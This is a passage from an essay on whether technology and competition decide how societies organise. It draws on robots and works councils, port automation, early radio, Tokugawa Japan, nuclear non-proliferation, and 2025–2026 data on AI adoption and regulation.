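The milder outcome in Germany may be due to its institutions, since German workers have stronger unions and more protection against dismissal than American workers. But car exports, among other things, could also explain it. Dauth and colleagues found that the new service jobs were linked to robots in car manufacturing rather than to robots elsewhere. Germany exports a great many cars, and cheaper production helps a carmaker more if it can sell to the whole world. The two countries differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

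Comparisons within Germany are more informative. Dauth and colleagues report that workers were displaced mainly in districts with weak unions. In *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, Byambasuren (2025) found that exposure to robots increased employers' power over workers in routine jobs in parts of East Germany with weak unions. He attributes this to employers' right to decide whom they employ, which means the threat of automation can weaken workers who still have their jobs.

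The most detailed evidence concerns works councils, which employees elect to represent them at work. A German council can veto a dismissal unless a labour court overrules it, and it has a say over working hours and monitoring. In *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025) linked a survey of about 15,000 workplaces to the employment records of all their workers. They matched workers at plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018 with similar workers elsewhere, then compared what happened next in plants with and without a council.

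In plants with a council, the arrival of robots made existing production workers about 4 percentage points more likely to stay with their employer, while plants without one showed no such effect. Councils also kept the wages of the most vulnerable workers (older employees and those in routine manual jobs) about 3.5 percent higher, mainly by preventing cuts. They did not stop plants from buying robots. Plants with councils bought better robots, trained more of their workers during the change and had faster productivity growth afterwards.

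Employees decide whether to elect a council, and councils are far more common in large plants, so an unmeasured difference between plants with and without councils could explain part of the result. Matching reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Still, the result is good evidence that the same kind of machine can affect workers differently in similar factories.

The institutions also protected some workers more than others. In the German districts with the most robots, people who already had factory jobs became more likely to stay at their original plant. The losses fell mostly on young people, because manufacturers hired fewer of them, much like the insurers described earlier that stopped taking trainees. Many young people found service jobs or went to university instead, and Dauth and colleagues think this group may have gained in the long run. But nobody consulted them, because a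 works council represents the people who already work at the plant.

### Automated and conventional ports

Container terminals give a sharper contrast, because the limit on automation is written into a contract. Rotterdam opened its first automated container terminal in 1993, with driverless vehicles that carry containers between the ships and the yard. At the terminals that opened there in 2015, operators control the quay cranes from an office. One of those terminals belongs to APM Terminals, a subsidiary of the shipping company Maersk. APM Terminals also runs a terminal in Elizabeth, New Jersey, which does the same work with containers of the same size, but dockworkers drive the machines there.

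The International Longshoremen's Association, the dockworkers' union on the US East and Gulf Coasts, closed the ports for three days in October 2024 over pay and automation. The six-year contract that its members ratified in February 2025 raises wages by about 62 percent and keeps an earlier ban on fully automated terminals and equipment. Employers can introduce other technology if they and the union agree on staffing.

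The contract is only part of the reason for the difference. Rotterdam built its newest terminals on land reclaimed from the sea, and it's much easier to automate an empty site than a busy one. Only a few percent of the world's container terminals have automated as much as Rotterdam's, and many of the others face no strong union. Some American terminals would probably have stayed conventional under any contract.

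One reason is that automation has often disappointed. In 2018 the consultancy McKinsey found that automation cut port terminals' operating costs by 15 to 35 percent but lowered their productivity by 7 to 15 percent. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, concluded in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. The US Government Accountability Office reported mixed effects in 2024. Automated equipment works steadily and fits more containers on an acre, but experienced crane drivers handle irregular situations faster. This evidence predates the most recent advances in AI, which could improve how machines handle such situations.

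If automation mainly saves labour and doesn't move ships faster, the ban mainly affects who gets the money. Suppose automation would save $50 a container at a port that handles four million containers a year. The ban would cost $200 million a year. If terminals passed the whole cost on, shoes shipped 10,000 pairs to a container would cost half a cent more per pair. Shoppers wouldn't notice, while a few thousand dockworkers have a strong reason to fight for the ban. But if the terminals face little competition, they might have kept the $200 million, in which case their shareholders pay for the ban. I don't know of a study that settles how the cost is divided on the East Coast.

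The West Coast union instead accepted automation in its 2008 contract, and several terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach have since automated. A study commissioned by the employers found that paid hours at two of those terminals rose faster than elsewhere because they handled more cargo. Union-supported research found that the same terminals had eliminated hundreds of jobs. Both could be right, since a terminal can attract work from its neighbours while using less labour for each container. Rotterdam's dockworkers also bargained over automation rather than blocking it, and after a strike in 2016 they won job guarantees until 2020.

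### Who owned the radio stations

Robots and ports show differences in deployment. Early radio is a better example of differences in ownership, because Britain and the United States used much the same receivers and transmitters in the 1920s.

The United States government gave radio licences to almost anyone who asked, and by the end of 1922 more than 500 stations were on the air. Radio manufacturers, department stores, newspapers and universities ran them, and it wasn't obvious how to pay for the programmes. Herbert Hoover, then the commerce secretary, said it was inconceivable that the country would let radio be "drowned in advertising chatter". David Sarnoff, a manager at the Radio Corporation of America, proposed that manufacturers fund a national non-profit broadcaster with a small share of their sales. In the summer of 1922, a New York station owned by the telephone company AT&T began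 to sell airtime. By the early 1930s advertising paid for most American radio, and in 1934 the Senate voted down a proposal to reserve a quarter of the channels for non-profit stations.

In Britain the Post Office already controlled wireless by law, and its officials wanted to avoid airwaves as crowded as America's. They licensed a single broadcaster, the British Broadcasting Company, which the radio manufacturers formed in 1922. Listeners paid ten shillings a year for a licence, and part of the money went to the company. On 1 January 1927 a public corporation with a royal charter replaced the company. John Reith, who had managed the company, stayed in charge, and the transmitters kept working. This is a fairly close precedent for the imagined overnight transfer of the clerk system from an insurer to a public agency.

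American radio listeners paid nothing beyond the price of a set and could choose among several stations in most cities. They heard a lot of comedy, dance music and serials. Sponsors often produced these programmes themselves, and soap manufacturers paid for so many daytime serials that people called them soap operas. The BBC carried no advertising and gave more time to classical music, talks and religion. On Sundays Reith allowed little else, and in the 1930s many British listeners spent the day tuned to Radio Luxembourg, which broadcast popular music and advertisements from the continent. Because the BBC had a monopoly, a politician it kept off the air had no other British station to go to.

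The BBC remained the only legal radio broadcaster based in Britain until 1973, so the full contrast with the United States lasted about fifty years. The two systems began to grow more alike in the 1960s. Pirate ships broadcast pop music to Britain from 1964, and the BBC started a pop station in 1967. That year the US Congress created a system of public broadcasting, though it withdrew the federal money in 2025. Much of the original difference survives. The BBC still carries no advertising on its British services, and households still pay for it through a licence fee, which now applies to television.

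Comparing two countries can't show that either could have adopted the other's system. Britain had a state telephone and telegraph service to build on, while the United States had a much larger territory and a stronger suspicion of government monopolies. But radio technology clearly didn't determine which system each country adopted, and for several years American opinion didn't either.

### Power and the direction of technology

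In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu, a co-author of the American robot study, and Simon Johnson offer a general account of cases like these. They argue that higher productivity raises wages only if the new technology increases what an additional worker can contribute and employers have to share the gains, either because they compete for workers or because the workers can bargain. Suppose 100 people in a factory make 1,000 chairs a day. If a machine lets 10 people make 1,200, output per person rises from 10 to 120, but the owner has no reason to hire an eleventh. A machine that let each of the 100 make better chairs might give the owner a reason to hire more. Acemoglu and Johnson think societies can influence which kind of machine they get, and that the people with the power to set the agenda usually decide.

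One of Acemoglu and Johnson's examples is the power loom. According to Findeisen and colleagues' summary, the loom raised productivity and its owners' profits in Britain, but it displaced many skilled weavers and workers' wages fell. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the broader gains of later generations partly to unions, voting rights and a change in the kind of technology that firms developed.

The timing of British wage growth is awkward for Acemoglu and Johnson's argument that workers need power to share in the gains from new technology. Wages started to rise clearly around the 1840s, when most working men still could not vote and unions had little legal protection. Someone who thinks that productivity growth eventually raises wages by itself can say that workers gained power after they had started to get richer. Acemoglu and Johnson can answer that early factory laws and protests already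 mattered by then, but this risks circularity. If we infer that workers had power from the fact that they gained, the theory can explain any outcome. To test it, we need a measure of power that doesn't depend on whether wages rose.

The presence of a works council is such a measure, and the German evidence supports a good part of the theory. Councils influenced what kind of robots plants bought and how workers were treated. But Findeisen and colleagues also found that where labour was scarce, councils had no effect on whether workers stayed. Replacing workers there was expensive, so plants without a council kept them just as often. Formal power therefore seems to matter most when the market gives employers little reason to keep people.

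It is also hard to know in advance which technologies will help workers. A government trying to favour such technologies in 1973 would have had to judge whether the personal computer was one of them. The computer turned out to help many professionals and replace many typists. A works council has an easier task because it assesses a particular robot in a particular plant.

### Machines that still needed people

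In all these cases, people remained necessary to most of the economy. Neither radio nor any of the 25 technologies in Comin and Mestieri's sample could have done most human work. Robots could weld a car door but could not clean an office or manage a computer network, so displaced German factory workers, or at least their younger relatives, could find other jobs. If a technology could do those jobs as well, the two service jobs that roughly made up for the jobs lost to each robot might never appear.

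The evidence from bargaining has the same limit. Works councils protected employees of firms that still needed employees, so their effect is little guide to what would happen at a plant that could run without any. The East Coast dockworkers had a strong position in October 2024 because nobody else could unload the ships. If the terminals could have operated without them, the strike would not have closed the ports, and the union would have had to rely on politicians to get the ban on automation.

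## Does competition push societies into the same arrangements?

The East Coast dockworkers can keep their ban on automated terminals partly because a shipping company with a container for New York can't unload it in Rotterdam instead. A society that declines to use a technology is in a weaker position if its rivals can take its business or territory. Allan Dafoe, who now works on safety and governance at Google DeepMind, built a general theory on this point, which he calls military–economic adaptationism. He published it in 2015 and explained it again in his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours.

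Opponents of technological determinism have said that a technology gives societies an option without forcing them to take it. Dafoe agrees, but adds that military and economic competition does force them to take it. A group can ignore a new technology until another group uses it to gain an advantage. The first group must then eventually copy the other or lose resources to it.

In Dafoe's scheme, this selection happens at several levels, with individual psychology and local decisions at the bottom, then culture, then economic and military competition, and the natural environment at the top. Two friends who want to paint in a new style can do so. To spread it everywhere, they need money and must avoid too much opposition. A whole way of living must compete for the land, food and capital it needs to sustain itself and spread. A society can do well in trade and still lose a war, or win its wars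 and exhaust its soil. The higher levels may take centuries to have an effect, but they limit what can survive at the lower ones.

A society can feel this pressure without losing a war. Governments can study other countries' defeats and reform before they suffer their own. Similarly, an insurer that hears of a rival's cheaper claims system may install one before it loses any customers.

This makes the theory hard to test. If the insurer installs the system, an observer can't easily tell whether competition left it no alternative or its managers only believed so. Dafoe concedes that one could attribute the same behaviour to an ideology, such as a belief in capitalism or military greatness. The theory also risks being circular. If every society that adopts a technology counts as a success for the theory, and any that doesn't is assumed not to have met its rival yet, no evidence could count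 against it.

### Why close studies find choice

Dafoe noticed that scholars who study technology through interviews and records of particular decisions usually conclude that people's ideas and choices determined the result, while those who study it over centuries usually conclude that people had little choice. He thinks both can be right. Wars are rare in any one place and decade, so a historian studying a single workshop will see engineers argue about designs but seldom see a war.

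Dafoe compares the scholar of long-run patterns in technology to someone who notices that the sea is highest when the moon is overhead. Colleagues who study how wind and thrown stones make waves might dismiss the claim because nobody can say how the moon would move water, but the pattern would still be real. Dafoe proposes competition as the mechanism behind the long-run patterns, and Cohen's theory of ownership needed a mechanism of this kind.

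The two kinds of study can therefore give different answers about the same insurer. A close study might correctly find that its managers could have kept the clerks in a given year, while a study of the whole industry might find that no insurer still had clerks thirty years later.

### Japan and the gun

Since most societies copy their rivals early, Dafoe looked for one that had stayed different for a long time. He chose Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1868. In his account, Japan had plenty of firearms at the start of this period. The shogunate gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the country had lost the technology. The samurai stayed at the top of society for two centuries.

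In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived in Japan with steamships that could move against the wind without sails. He demonstrated his cannon and promised to return with more ships. As Ran recounts on the history site Not Even Past, Perry indicated during the negotiations that he was willing to use force, and in 1854 a treaty opened Japan to American trade and diplomacy. Years of upheaval followed, and in 1868 a new government took power in the emperor's name and set out to learn what it could from the West.

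The part about the guns follows *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), a popular book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English. Japanese historians have rejected its main claim since the 1980s. Enomoto (2018) sets out their evidence in an article with the same title. In 1588 the ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered villagers to surrender all weapons, including guns. In practice, officials mostly restricted who could carry swords, because swords distinguished the warrior class. Villagers kept their guns for hunting and to protect their crops from boar and deer. In one mountain district, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers owned more than 1,000 guns, while the warriors had 200.

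Japan restricted the use of guns against people. In 1610, the shogunate threatened to annihilate any village that used weapons in a dispute over land or water. Villages kept their guns under close control, and one took a gun away from a man whose neighbours considered him selfish. Lords and villagers also seem to have had an informal understanding that they would not shoot at each other. Protesters who brought guns fired them only as signals.

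Perrin was partly right. The shogunate controlled a leading centre of gunmaking and paid its smiths a stipend whether or not they produced anything, and output fell steeply from the middle of the seventeenth century. Scholars disagree about why. Alexander Astroth, quoted in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (lupusyonderboy, 2021), says the shogunate deliberately ended manufacturing and innovation. The alternative explanation is that people at peace had little use for new guns.

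The answer affects how Japan fits Dafoe's theory. If the government ended innovation on purpose, Japan is an example of a choice that lasted until foreigners could overrule it. If innovation ended because of peace, Japan had little competition to resist, since its civil wars were over and the sea kept most enemies away. The theory can explain either version, but Japan is a poor example of a society that gave up a useful weapon and forgot how to make it.

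Smith, in *Five Myths About Early Modern Japan*, calls it a mythology that Perry turned an isolated and despotic feudal country into a modern nation by opening it, which is the usual story. Dutch and Chinese merchants had traded at Nagasaki throughout the period, and Japanese officials learned from them that Britain had defeated China in the Opium War of 1839–42. The domain of Saga, which helped to guard Nagasaki, was casting iron cannon with the help of a Dutch manual before Perry's ships appeared. Its lord was responding to a defeat he had only heard about, as Dafoe's account of imitation would predict. Dafoe's conclusion still holds, because once Western navies could reach Japan in force, its rulers could no longer keep the old order.

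### Japan after 1868

Within a decade the new government had introduced conscription and compulsory schooling, opened a railway and abolished the samurai's stipends. Japan probably couldn't have defended itself without most of these changes. A hereditary warrior class that lived off the rice tax couldn't pay for a steam navy. The historian Steve Ericson says in the Association for Asian Studies' *World History* that Japan was the only non-Western country to begin industrialising successfully in this period and was a world power by 1905.

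Japan's political institutions were less predictable. The constitution of 1889 drew heavily on Prussia's and declared the emperor sacred. It also created an elected lower house, but only about one person in a hundred could vote for it. The state founded model factories and then sold many of them cheaply to private owners, some of whom built the family-controlled conglomerates that dominated Japanese industry until 1945. Other great powers of 1905 had different institutions. The United States and France were republics, Britain had a powerful parliament and Russia had an autocrat.

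After 1945 Japan industrialised further as a parliamentary democracy. Dafoe cites the quick return of Japan and Germany to their pre-war growth paths as an example of a trend that seems to persist whatever people do. Both recovered under new political systems, which suggests that the growth path did not depend on the old ones. But Japan didn't freely choose its new constitution, because American occupation officials wrote the first draft. War can spread an arrangement simply because the winners prefer it, even if the arrangement didn't help them win.

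Competition therefore ruled out the samurai order but left more than one replacement possible. That would have been little comfort to the people who most wanted to preserve the old order, but for those who cared about voting rights or factory ownership, much was still undecided.

### The British grid

Dafoe's second example comes from Thomas Hughes, a historian of electrical systems. Britain began with many small local power systems, which Hughes thought suited the country's attachment to local government. London alone had dozens of suppliers using many different voltages and frequencies. A household that moved across the city might have had to replace its lamps. Small stations also wasted fuel, because each needed its own spare capacity for breakdowns and busy hours.

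Britain began to replace this arrangement in 1926, when Parliament passed the law that led to the national grid, and engineers had finished most of the original network by the mid-1930s. In the interview, Dafoe puts the change too late, at the Second World War, when he says the arrangement's costs became excessive. In 2015 he had pointed to the First World War, which fits the record better. Munitions factories had needed far more power than local stations could easily supply, and official committees began to recommend larger systems before the war was over. But Parliament acted eight years after the armistice, mainly out of concern about the high price of electricity. Economic competition probably deserves at least as much credit as war.

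The grid also shows that an efficient technical system can leave the choice of ownership open, since Britain has run recognisably the same grid under three kinds of ownership. The 1926 law created a public corporation to run the high-voltage lines, while companies and town councils went on owning the power stations and selling electricity to households. A Labour government nationalised the whole industry in 1948, and a Conservative one began to privatise it in 1990. The independent local system, which Hughes had connected with British democracy, did disappear.

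### Measuring pressure from abroad

Two case studies can't show how strong the pressure is in general, especially since Dafoe picked them to illustrate his theory. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad look for this pressure in data on 20 technologies, such as railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They ask whether countries adopt technology faster when power is spread more evenly among states.

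Their reasoning starts with a government that chooses how strongly to support a new technology, from s = 0 (it blocks the technology) to s = 1. Established firms want less support and consumers want more, and both groups reward the government for doing as they wish. There is also a chance p of a dispute with another state, whose strength could lie anywhere within a range of width 2γ. The government ends up maximising

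3V(s; τ) + g_f(s) + g_c(s), where τ = p/γ.

Here g_f is the firms' direct benefit from the technology, which falls as s rises, and g_c is the consumers' direct benefit, which increases with s. V is the expected payoff from disputes. It counts three times because the government, the firms and the consumers all suffer if the country loses. When τ goes up, an extra unit of support is worth more to all three, so the government chooses a higher s. Even firms that dislike the technology resist it less.

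Competition is fiercer when rivals are similarly strong, because a small gain is more likely to change the outcome. If most of a country's rivals are far stronger or far weaker than it is, one more railway line won't change the result of a dispute.

To measure how concentrated power is, Milner and Solstad take each state's average share π of the world's population, urban population, soldiers, military spending, energy use, and iron and steel production. With n states, the index is

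√[(Σπ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)].

The index is 0 if all states are equal and 1 if one state has everything. If one of five states has 60 percent of the total and the others have 10 percent each, the index is 0.5. Since 1820, the index has stayed between about 0.22 and 0.42.

A fall in the index from 0.28 to 0.24, which is one standard deviation, was associated with a rise in the yearly growth of technology use per person from 4.26 to 5.6 percent. At those rates, use would multiply by about 3.1 over twenty years instead of 2.3. The effect was larger than that of a similar change in a country's level of democracy, or of a war or civil war in the previous year. The relationship grew about 20 percent stronger when Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines, the two technologies least likely to help in a conflict. Changes in concentration also helped predict later changes in adoption,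 but the reverse was not true.

The result is less precise than it looks. The main analysis has 82,567 observations, but every country shares the same concentration figure in a given year, so there are fewer than 200 different values. When Milner and Solstad used one observation per year, they found an effect of about the same size. But concentration changes slowly, so 188 years of data provide far fewer than 188 independent observations, and anything else that rose and fell over the same decades could explain the result. The index also includes steel and energy, which depend on technology, though the results held when Milner and Solstad left those out.

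The study supports Dafoe on the speed of adoption, but it doesn't show that countries end up with the same arrangements. Using similar data, Comin and Mestieri found that over the same two centuries countries grew further apart in how intensively they used new technologies.

Milner and Solstad's case study of Swedish railways illustrates the difference. For more than 25 years, the Swedish parliament refused to pay for railways, and attempts to raise private money failed. The Crimean War, which began in October 1853, made Sweden's politicians worry about security, and they soon approved a large programme of state railways. Its planners took defence needs into account. By the early 1870s railways took almost 15 percent of government revenue. Danger from abroad helps to explain why Sweden built railways when it did, but not why the state owned the main lines, since Britain had built its network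 with private companies. Milner and Solstad quote a historian who says public ownership in Sweden was "by no means predetermined".

### Do industrial societies grow alike?

In *Industrialism and Industrial Man* (1960), the labour economists Clark Kerr, John Dunlop, Frederick Harbison and Charles Myers proposed that industry itself makes societies more similar. They observed that very different groups had led countries into industrialisation, including royal dynasties, merchants, communist revolutionaries, colonial officials and nationalist leaders. But they argued that every industrial country needs technical education, workers who can change jobs, large cities, large organisations, and rules to settle disputes between managers and workers. Kerr and his co-authors expected these needs to gradually outweigh the differences in origin, so that all industrial societies would approach "pluralistic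 industrialism", in which the state, employers and organised occupations share power.

The prediction did well on schools, cities and bureaucracies, which spread almost everywhere that industry did, but badly on politics. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 rather than gradually becoming a pluralist society, and China became the world's largest manufacturer under a single ruling party.

In *Varieties of Capitalism* (2001), Peter Hall and David Soskice made the best-known case for lasting differences between economies. They contrasted liberal market economies, such as the United States and Britain, with coordinated market economies, such as Germany and Japan. American firms rely more on short contracts, open competition and investors who can sell at any time. German firms rely more on industry-wide wage agreements, apprenticeships and long relationships with banks and suppliers.

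Hall and Soskice think both types last because the parts of each support one another. A German firm can spend three years training an apprentice because workers stay for a long time, and industry-wide wages make it harder for a rival to lure them away. Workers can stay during a recession because the firm's lenders are patient. If its investors demanded quick returns, the firm might have to dismiss the people it had just trained.

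Suppose that long-term jobs combined with patient investors produce an output of 10, and that short-term jobs combined with impatient investors also produce 10, but that either mixture produces only 7. Competition will put a country with a mixture at a disadvantage, but it won't favor one consistent system over the other. A country that already has one of these systems would have to pass through a less productive mixture to reach the other, so strong competition can preserve differences between countries as well as remove them.

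This depends on the two totals staying close. If a new technology raised one to 14 and left the other at 10, the second system would struggle to compete. Critics of Hall and Soskice also say that the German system is eroding. Collective agreements covered about three quarters of employees in western Germany in the mid-1990s and now cover about half of employees in Germany as a whole. But workers in Germany still elect councils and serve apprenticeships on a scale unknown in the United States. These differences have lasted for decades despite intense trade. Dafoe could fairly answer that a few decades is a short time in his theory.

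### What it costs to hold back

How long a society can keep an arrangement that its rivals have abandoned depends on how much the arrangement slows its growth. If two countries start at equal size and one accepts a restraint that lowers its yearly growth rate by g, then after t years it will be e^(−gt) times the size of its rival.

| Growth lost per year | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
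|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 1 percentage point | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 10 percentage points | 37% | 0.7% | 0.005% |

If a country loses a tenth of a percentage point of annual growth, it will be only slightly behind its competitors after a lifetime, but if it loses ten points, its economy will be a tiny fraction the size of theirs.

The time available also depends on how far a country can fall behind before its rivals can dictate to it. If it is safe while its relative size is above m, it has ln(1/m)/g years. A country with an open land border might need to be at least half its neighbour's size, which gives it 69 years if it loses one point of growth a year. An island might be safe at a tenth of its rival's size, which gives it 230 years at the same rate, but only 23 if it loses ten points a year. Rob Wiblin, Dafoe's interviewer, said Japan could fall a long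 way behind because the sea made it hard to invade.

The formula assumes that no wealth or technology passes between the two countries, that neither conquers the other, and that g never changes. But technology does pass between countries, and a country far behind can grow quickly by copying, as Japan did after 1868, so the gap need not keep widening. Conquest could end the experiment much sooner than the formula implies. g may also start small and then increase, because an economy that kept people in every decision might lose little while AI systems were only slightly faster than its clerks, but a great deal once they were a thousand times faster.

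Many restraints don't reduce growth after the first loss. If a rule that a clerk must review every refused insurance claim reduces a country's output by 0.1 percent, and the industry improves as fast as before, the country's economy is 0.1 percent smaller than its rival's after one year and still 0.1 percent smaller after a hundred. The ban on automated ports may be such a restraint. Someone who says that competition will force a country to give up such a rule should explain why the loss would compound. It might compound if the restrained activity drives further progress, as AI research could if AI systems did most of it.

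A country can also have a smaller economy than its rival without being poor. If it grows by 1 percent a year, it will be about 65 percent richer after 50 years, even if its neighbour has grown by 2 percent and is far ahead. Its people could reasonably accept this if the neighbour had no way to use its size against them. The case for accepting no growth at all is weaker. Perrin believed Tokugawa Japan showed that a no-growth economy was compatible with prosperity and civilisation, but the historian Watt (1979), reviewing Perrin's book in *a giant step back*, could not see that it did.

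Dafoe accepts that the pressure varies. He says military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, though politicians who warn that a rival is gaining a strategic advantage can still persuade their countries to reform.

### Agreements and the bomb

The main reply to Dafoe is that societies can weaken selection by agreement. The example so far has assumed that each country decides alone. If both countries accept the same restraint, neither falls behind the other, and g drops out of the comparison however much each gives up. An agreement works only if each country can check that the others comply and would lose more by cheating than it would gain.

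Nuclear weapons are the most important test. They offer about as large a military advantage as any technology, and many countries could build them. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states. Today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

Competition has not forced every state capable of making nuclear weapons to build or keep them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to inspections. The five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament, and all parties undertook to share peaceful nuclear technology. Nearly every country joined. Sweden had already given up a serious weapons programme, and South Africa later dismantled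 the six bombs it had built.

A sceptic can argue from the same history that the strongest states kept the advantage and denied it to weaker ones, as a theory of military competition would predict. None of the five recognised nuclear powers gave up its weapons. Germany and Japan could do without their own partly because the United States promised to defend them with American ones. When South Korea and Taiwan tried to develop nuclear weapons in the 1970s, American pressure stopped them. The sceptic can add that Ukraine handed over the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances about its borders, and that Russia, which had given those assurances, later invaded it.

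Both readings are partly right. The treaty and the alliances around it changed what dozens of states did but did not disarm the strongest. Milner and Solstad's theory helps explain why the arrangement was possible. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear technology during the Cold War, when power was highly concentrated. That concentration slowed the adoption of ordinary technology, but it also made nuclear technology easier to restrain, because two dominant states can police an agreement more easily than ten equal ones can.

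AI would be harder to restrain in this way, because a country that declined to use it throughout its economy might lose growth every year, and no ally's promise of military protection would make up for that. Going without nuclear weapons doesn't slow a country's growth. Germany and Japan became two of the world's richest countries without them, and gave up very little because an ally protected them. An agreement limited to a few dangerous uses of AI, such as systems that design weapons, would be more like the nuclear case, provided that inspectors could tell those uses apart from ordinary ones.

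## How much do the uses and rules of AI differ between countries and companies?

Comparing countries and companies today can show whether people with access to much the same AI systems already use and govern them differently, and whether anybody chose the differences. It can't settle whether AI will eventually push societies into one pattern, because competition can take decades to remove an arrangement and people have used today's systems for only a few years.

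### How many people use AI

Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) provides the broadest comparison. It measures the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have used a generative AI product, meaning one that produces text, images or code on request. In the first quarter of 2026 the share was 70.1 percent in the United Arab Emirates and 31.3 percent in the United States, which ranked 21st even though American companies built most of the leading models. The full report (Microsoft, 2026) put Norway, Ireland and France at just under half.

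The average AI adoption rate was 27.5 percent in the Global North (broadly, the richer countries) and 15.4 percent in the Global South. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* gives rates of 24.7 and 14.1 percent for the second half of 2025. The gap therefore widened from 10.6 to 12.1 percentage points in one reporting period.

Microsoft estimates AI use from data on its own software, then adjusts for people who use other companies' devices. In countries where people go online mainly by phone, the estimate depends mostly on that adjustment. Microsoft also counts someone who once asked a chatbot for a recipe the same as a programmer who uses one all day.

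Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, divides each country's share of Claude.ai use by its share of working-age people. A country with 1 percent of working-age people and 2 percent of the use scores 2. In Anthropic's September 2025 report, Singapore scored 4.6, Canada 2.9, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Unlike Microsoft's index, this one reflects how much people use the product, but it covers only one company's product. Claude is especially popular with programmers, and Anthropic doesn't offer it in China.

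### How far income explains the gap

Anthropic found that Claude use per person was about 0.7 percent higher in countries with 1 percent higher GDP per person. Singapore's GDP per person is roughly 33 times India's, so this pattern predicts about 12 times as much use per person. The actual ratio was 17, so income accounts for much of the difference, but not all of it.

Income predicts AI use much less well among rich countries. GDP per person is nearly twice as high in the United States as in France, yet Microsoft's data show that the share of people who use AI is about a third lower in the United States.

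Anthropic (2026) said in its January report that GDP per person still explained uneven AI adoption well. *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) disputes that claim and a Financial Times headline that warned of deepening inequality based on the same report. Even a close correlation would not establish the cause, because richer countries also have more office jobs, better internet connections and a steadier power supply. According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, nearly four billion people lack the basics they need to use AI.

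AI use also varies with language. Microsoft found lower adoption in countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages have little text for training models, even after adjusting for GDP and internet access. It attributes part of the growth in adoption in Asia in early 2026 to models that handle Asian languages better. An office in Laos therefore doesn't really have the same capability as an office in Ireland, even if both have access to the same AI service.

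Most of the gap in AI use between rich and poor countries seems to resemble the one Comin and Mestieri found for older technologies, and few people in poor countries chose it. Gaps between rich countries are more likely to reflect choices, since governments and employers there could afford to use AI more or less widely. But even the Emirates' lead may have other explanations, such as a workforce made up largely of working-age migrants.

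### Three answers for American workplaces

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) draws on a nationally representative survey that the bureau runs every two weeks. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17 to 20 percent of firms said they used AI, and 20 to 23 percent expected to use it within six months. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August that the share had risen from 18 to 22 percent in eight months.

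Earlier figures from the survey aren't comparable because the bureau changed its question in November 2025. It used to ask whether a firm used AI in producing goods or services, and it began to ask about use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). An insurer that used AI only to write job advertisements should have answered no in October and yes in December.

Measured AI use also depends on whether a survey counts firms or individuals. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI around the turn of the year, but that these firms accounted for 32 percent of employment, because large firms are more likely to use AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports a survey in which about 41 percent of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025. Some of them may use a chatbot without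 their employer's knowledge.

Estimates of American AI adoption at work were 18, 32 and 41 percent at about the same time, depending on the survey. Comparing a survey of firms in one country with a survey of workers in another could therefore show a large difference where none existed.

### Replacing people or assisting them

The Census survey counts an insurer as an AI user whether it has replaced its clerks with AI or given each of them a chatbot. To compare how people use AI, and not only how much, we need to know what they ask it to do.

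Anthropic sorts conversations with Claude into automation, in which the user hands over a task, and augmentation, in which the user learns something, revises a draft with Claude or asks for feedback. In its January report, augmentation made up just over half of conversations on Claude.ai. Automation dominated traffic through Anthropic's programming interface, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. Much the same models therefore serve both purposes, and how a customer connects to them is a good predictor of whether the use is automation or augmentation.

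Countries may also differ in how people use AI. Briefly's *Anthropic Economic Index*, a summary of the September 2025 report, says that people in high-use countries favoured augmentation, while automation was more common in low-use ones. One possible reason is that a country's first users are unusual. If they are mostly freelance programmers who hand whole coding tasks to AI, the pattern will change when teachers and accountants start using it.

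The split between automation and augmentation also changes quickly. In the September report, conversations in which users simply told Claude to complete a task had risen from 27 to 39 percent of the total, and automation had overtaken augmentation for the first time. By January, augmentation was ahead again. A difference between countries in this split is therefore weak evidence of a lasting national style.

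Automating a task is also different from replacing a worker. A clerk who tells Claude to write a whole refusal letter has automated the letter but kept her job. Working out a redundancy plan with Claude over several revisions counts as augmentation, even though the plan is meant to cut jobs. Current data show that places differ in how much they use AI and suggest that they also differ in how they use it. There is no equivalent yet for AI of the research that tracked what happened to jobs in Germany and the United States after the introduction of industrial robots.

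### Rules in Europe, China and the United States

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company, including foreign ones, that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU. Since August 2025, developers of new models have had to document them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model, order its withdrawal and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly revenue.

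These powers are too new to have much of a record, but companies reacted to the law before the Commission could enforce it. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary EU code meant to help developers comply, and Meta refused. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed another part of the Act, the duties for high-risk uses, to December 2027 and August 2028. Those uses include setting prices for life and health insurance.

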